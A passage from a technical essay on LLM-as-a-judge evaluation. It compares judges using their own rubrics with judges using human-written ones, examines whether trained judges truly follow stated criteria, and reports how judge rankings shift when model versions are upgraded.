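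The judges improved a little when they wrote their own rubrics and a great deal when they used human-written ones. Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap for GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it sampled 32 instead of four.

The results also give a minimum for the share of a judge's errors that human rubrics corrected. DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on 42.2% of pairs with its own rubrics and 15.1% with human ones, so the human rubrics must have corrected at least 64% of its errors (27.1 of 42.2 points). For each of the seven judges, this minimum is at least 50%. Judges can evidently apply good criteria even when these overturn the verdicts they reached with their own rubrics.

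Some human rubrics leave the judge little to do, though. One user asks what 120,000 in savings will come to after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. Under the human rubric, a good answer identifies the missing rate and requests it. One answer does so, and the other assumes 3% and calculates. The rubric's writer had already noticed the problem, so the judge only had to look for a request. If told only to prefer the "more correct" answer, the judge would have to identify the problem itself. The pairs were also selected to be misleading, which kept accuracy without a rubric low, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

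Some of the errors judges make with human rubrics are failures to follow the rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer did not meet this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. The judge had detected the failure, so misreading the criterion or lacking the skill to check it does not explain the verdict.

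This suggests that judges need separate training for writing criteria and for following them. In the experiments by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, the reference rubrics mainly improved the judge's choice of criteria, while the probe mainly improved its verdicts on them.

### Following the criterion or judging better?

A judge may score higher after training because it follows the criterion or because it has become better at recognising good answers. Comparing its score with the score a judge could reach without reading the criterion helps tell these apart.

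| Method | Before and after training | Possible score without reading the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 82% → 97% | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues | 71% → 82% | about 71% |
| Qian and colleagues, single criterion | not measured → 70% | roughly 58% to 72% |
| Zangooei and colleagues, macro-F1 | 74.5 → 90.4 | no lower than with it |

Only the test by Jia and colleagues holds such a judge to 50%, though GPT-4o wrote its criteria for training and testing alike.

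FsfairX, an ordinary reward model not trained to follow principles, reached 71.4% accuracy on RABench. The answers came from ten models of very different strength, and the stronger ones probably wrote better answers as well as following the principle more closely. The trained judge achieved about 37% of the possible improvement over 71.4%. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy was 67.4%, so the principles clearly contributed something.

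The range for the image judge comes from two readings of one statistic. The judge was right on 79.1% of overall preferences, and 35.4% of the test cases contain a reversal, where the criterion changes which image is better. If 35.4% of the criterion labels oppose the overall label, a judge that always repeated its overall verdict would be right on 0.646 × 0.791 + 0.354 × 0.209, or 58% of all criterion labels. If instead 35.4% of the image pairs each have one reversed criterion out of three, it would be right on 72%. Both figures ignore ties. The observed 69.7% falls between them, so it can't show whether the judge follows the criterion, but accuracy on the reversed cases alone would.

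Zangooei and colleagues trained each adapter on one criterion, always worded the same way, so an adapter could learn to judge that criterion very well without learning to follow a different one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation (2024)* found a related problem in older fine-tuned judges, whose accuracy fell sharply when the form of grading differed from their training.

A fairer test would train one adapter on all six criteria, then have it judge the same answer under several of them. The refusal to explain pickpocketing should pass the criterion on harmful content but would probably fail the one on whether a text reads as if a person wrote it. All these judges could also be tested with the criterion families that Uyar used. Reversing the criterion would show whether a judge had only become better at finding good answers, and paraphrasing it would show whether the judge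 had learned the phrasing of its training data.

### A new version needs a new test

Passing such a test is evidence about one set of weights, and developers replace judges often. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the old and new versions of three open models the same machine-learning research proposals, prompt and rubric, and compared which proposals each version put in the top 30%.

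The new version replaced 37% of that group for Qwen (3.5 to 3.6), 39% for Gemma (3 to 4) and 59% for Mistral-Small (3.1 to 3.2). Some of this is noise, because rerunning a single version also changes its selection. Beyond that noise, the new version accounted for 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral-Small, so Gemma is the clearest case of a real change in ranking.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

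score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b),

where each *z* is the judge's assessment of one criterion, each *w* is that criterion's weight, *b* is general leniency and *g* converts the total to the rating scale. If only *b* changes, a simple adjustment can make old and new scores comparable. If the weights change, some proposals trade places and no adjustment of the scores can restore their order. Gemma's new version was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a general change in leniency can't describe it.

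Mistral-Small 3.2 had a different fault: it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores but made no difference to version 3.1, so a wording test on the older version would not have revealed the problem.

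The study measured one overall score, so it doesn't show how often an upgrade changes criterion following. But a small change could be enough to reverse a verdict. The threshold on the pasta pair was a leakage of 0.4, so an upgrade that raised the leakage from 0.3 to 0.5 would reverse the correctness verdict even with the same prompt.

Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals before a new version goes into use. The check tests first whether the scores have collapsed, then whether the ranking has moved by more than noise, and finally whether only the leniency has changed. The equivalent for criterion following is to keep a labelled set of conflict pairs and run both versions on it several times. A small set can understate how much the judge has changed. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions put 12.5% of 48 test proposals on opposite sides of the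 cut-off, but 33% of the larger pool. The pairs should also resemble the answers the judge will grade, because a judge's ability can depend on the material. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, could still tell good from bad in code reviews.
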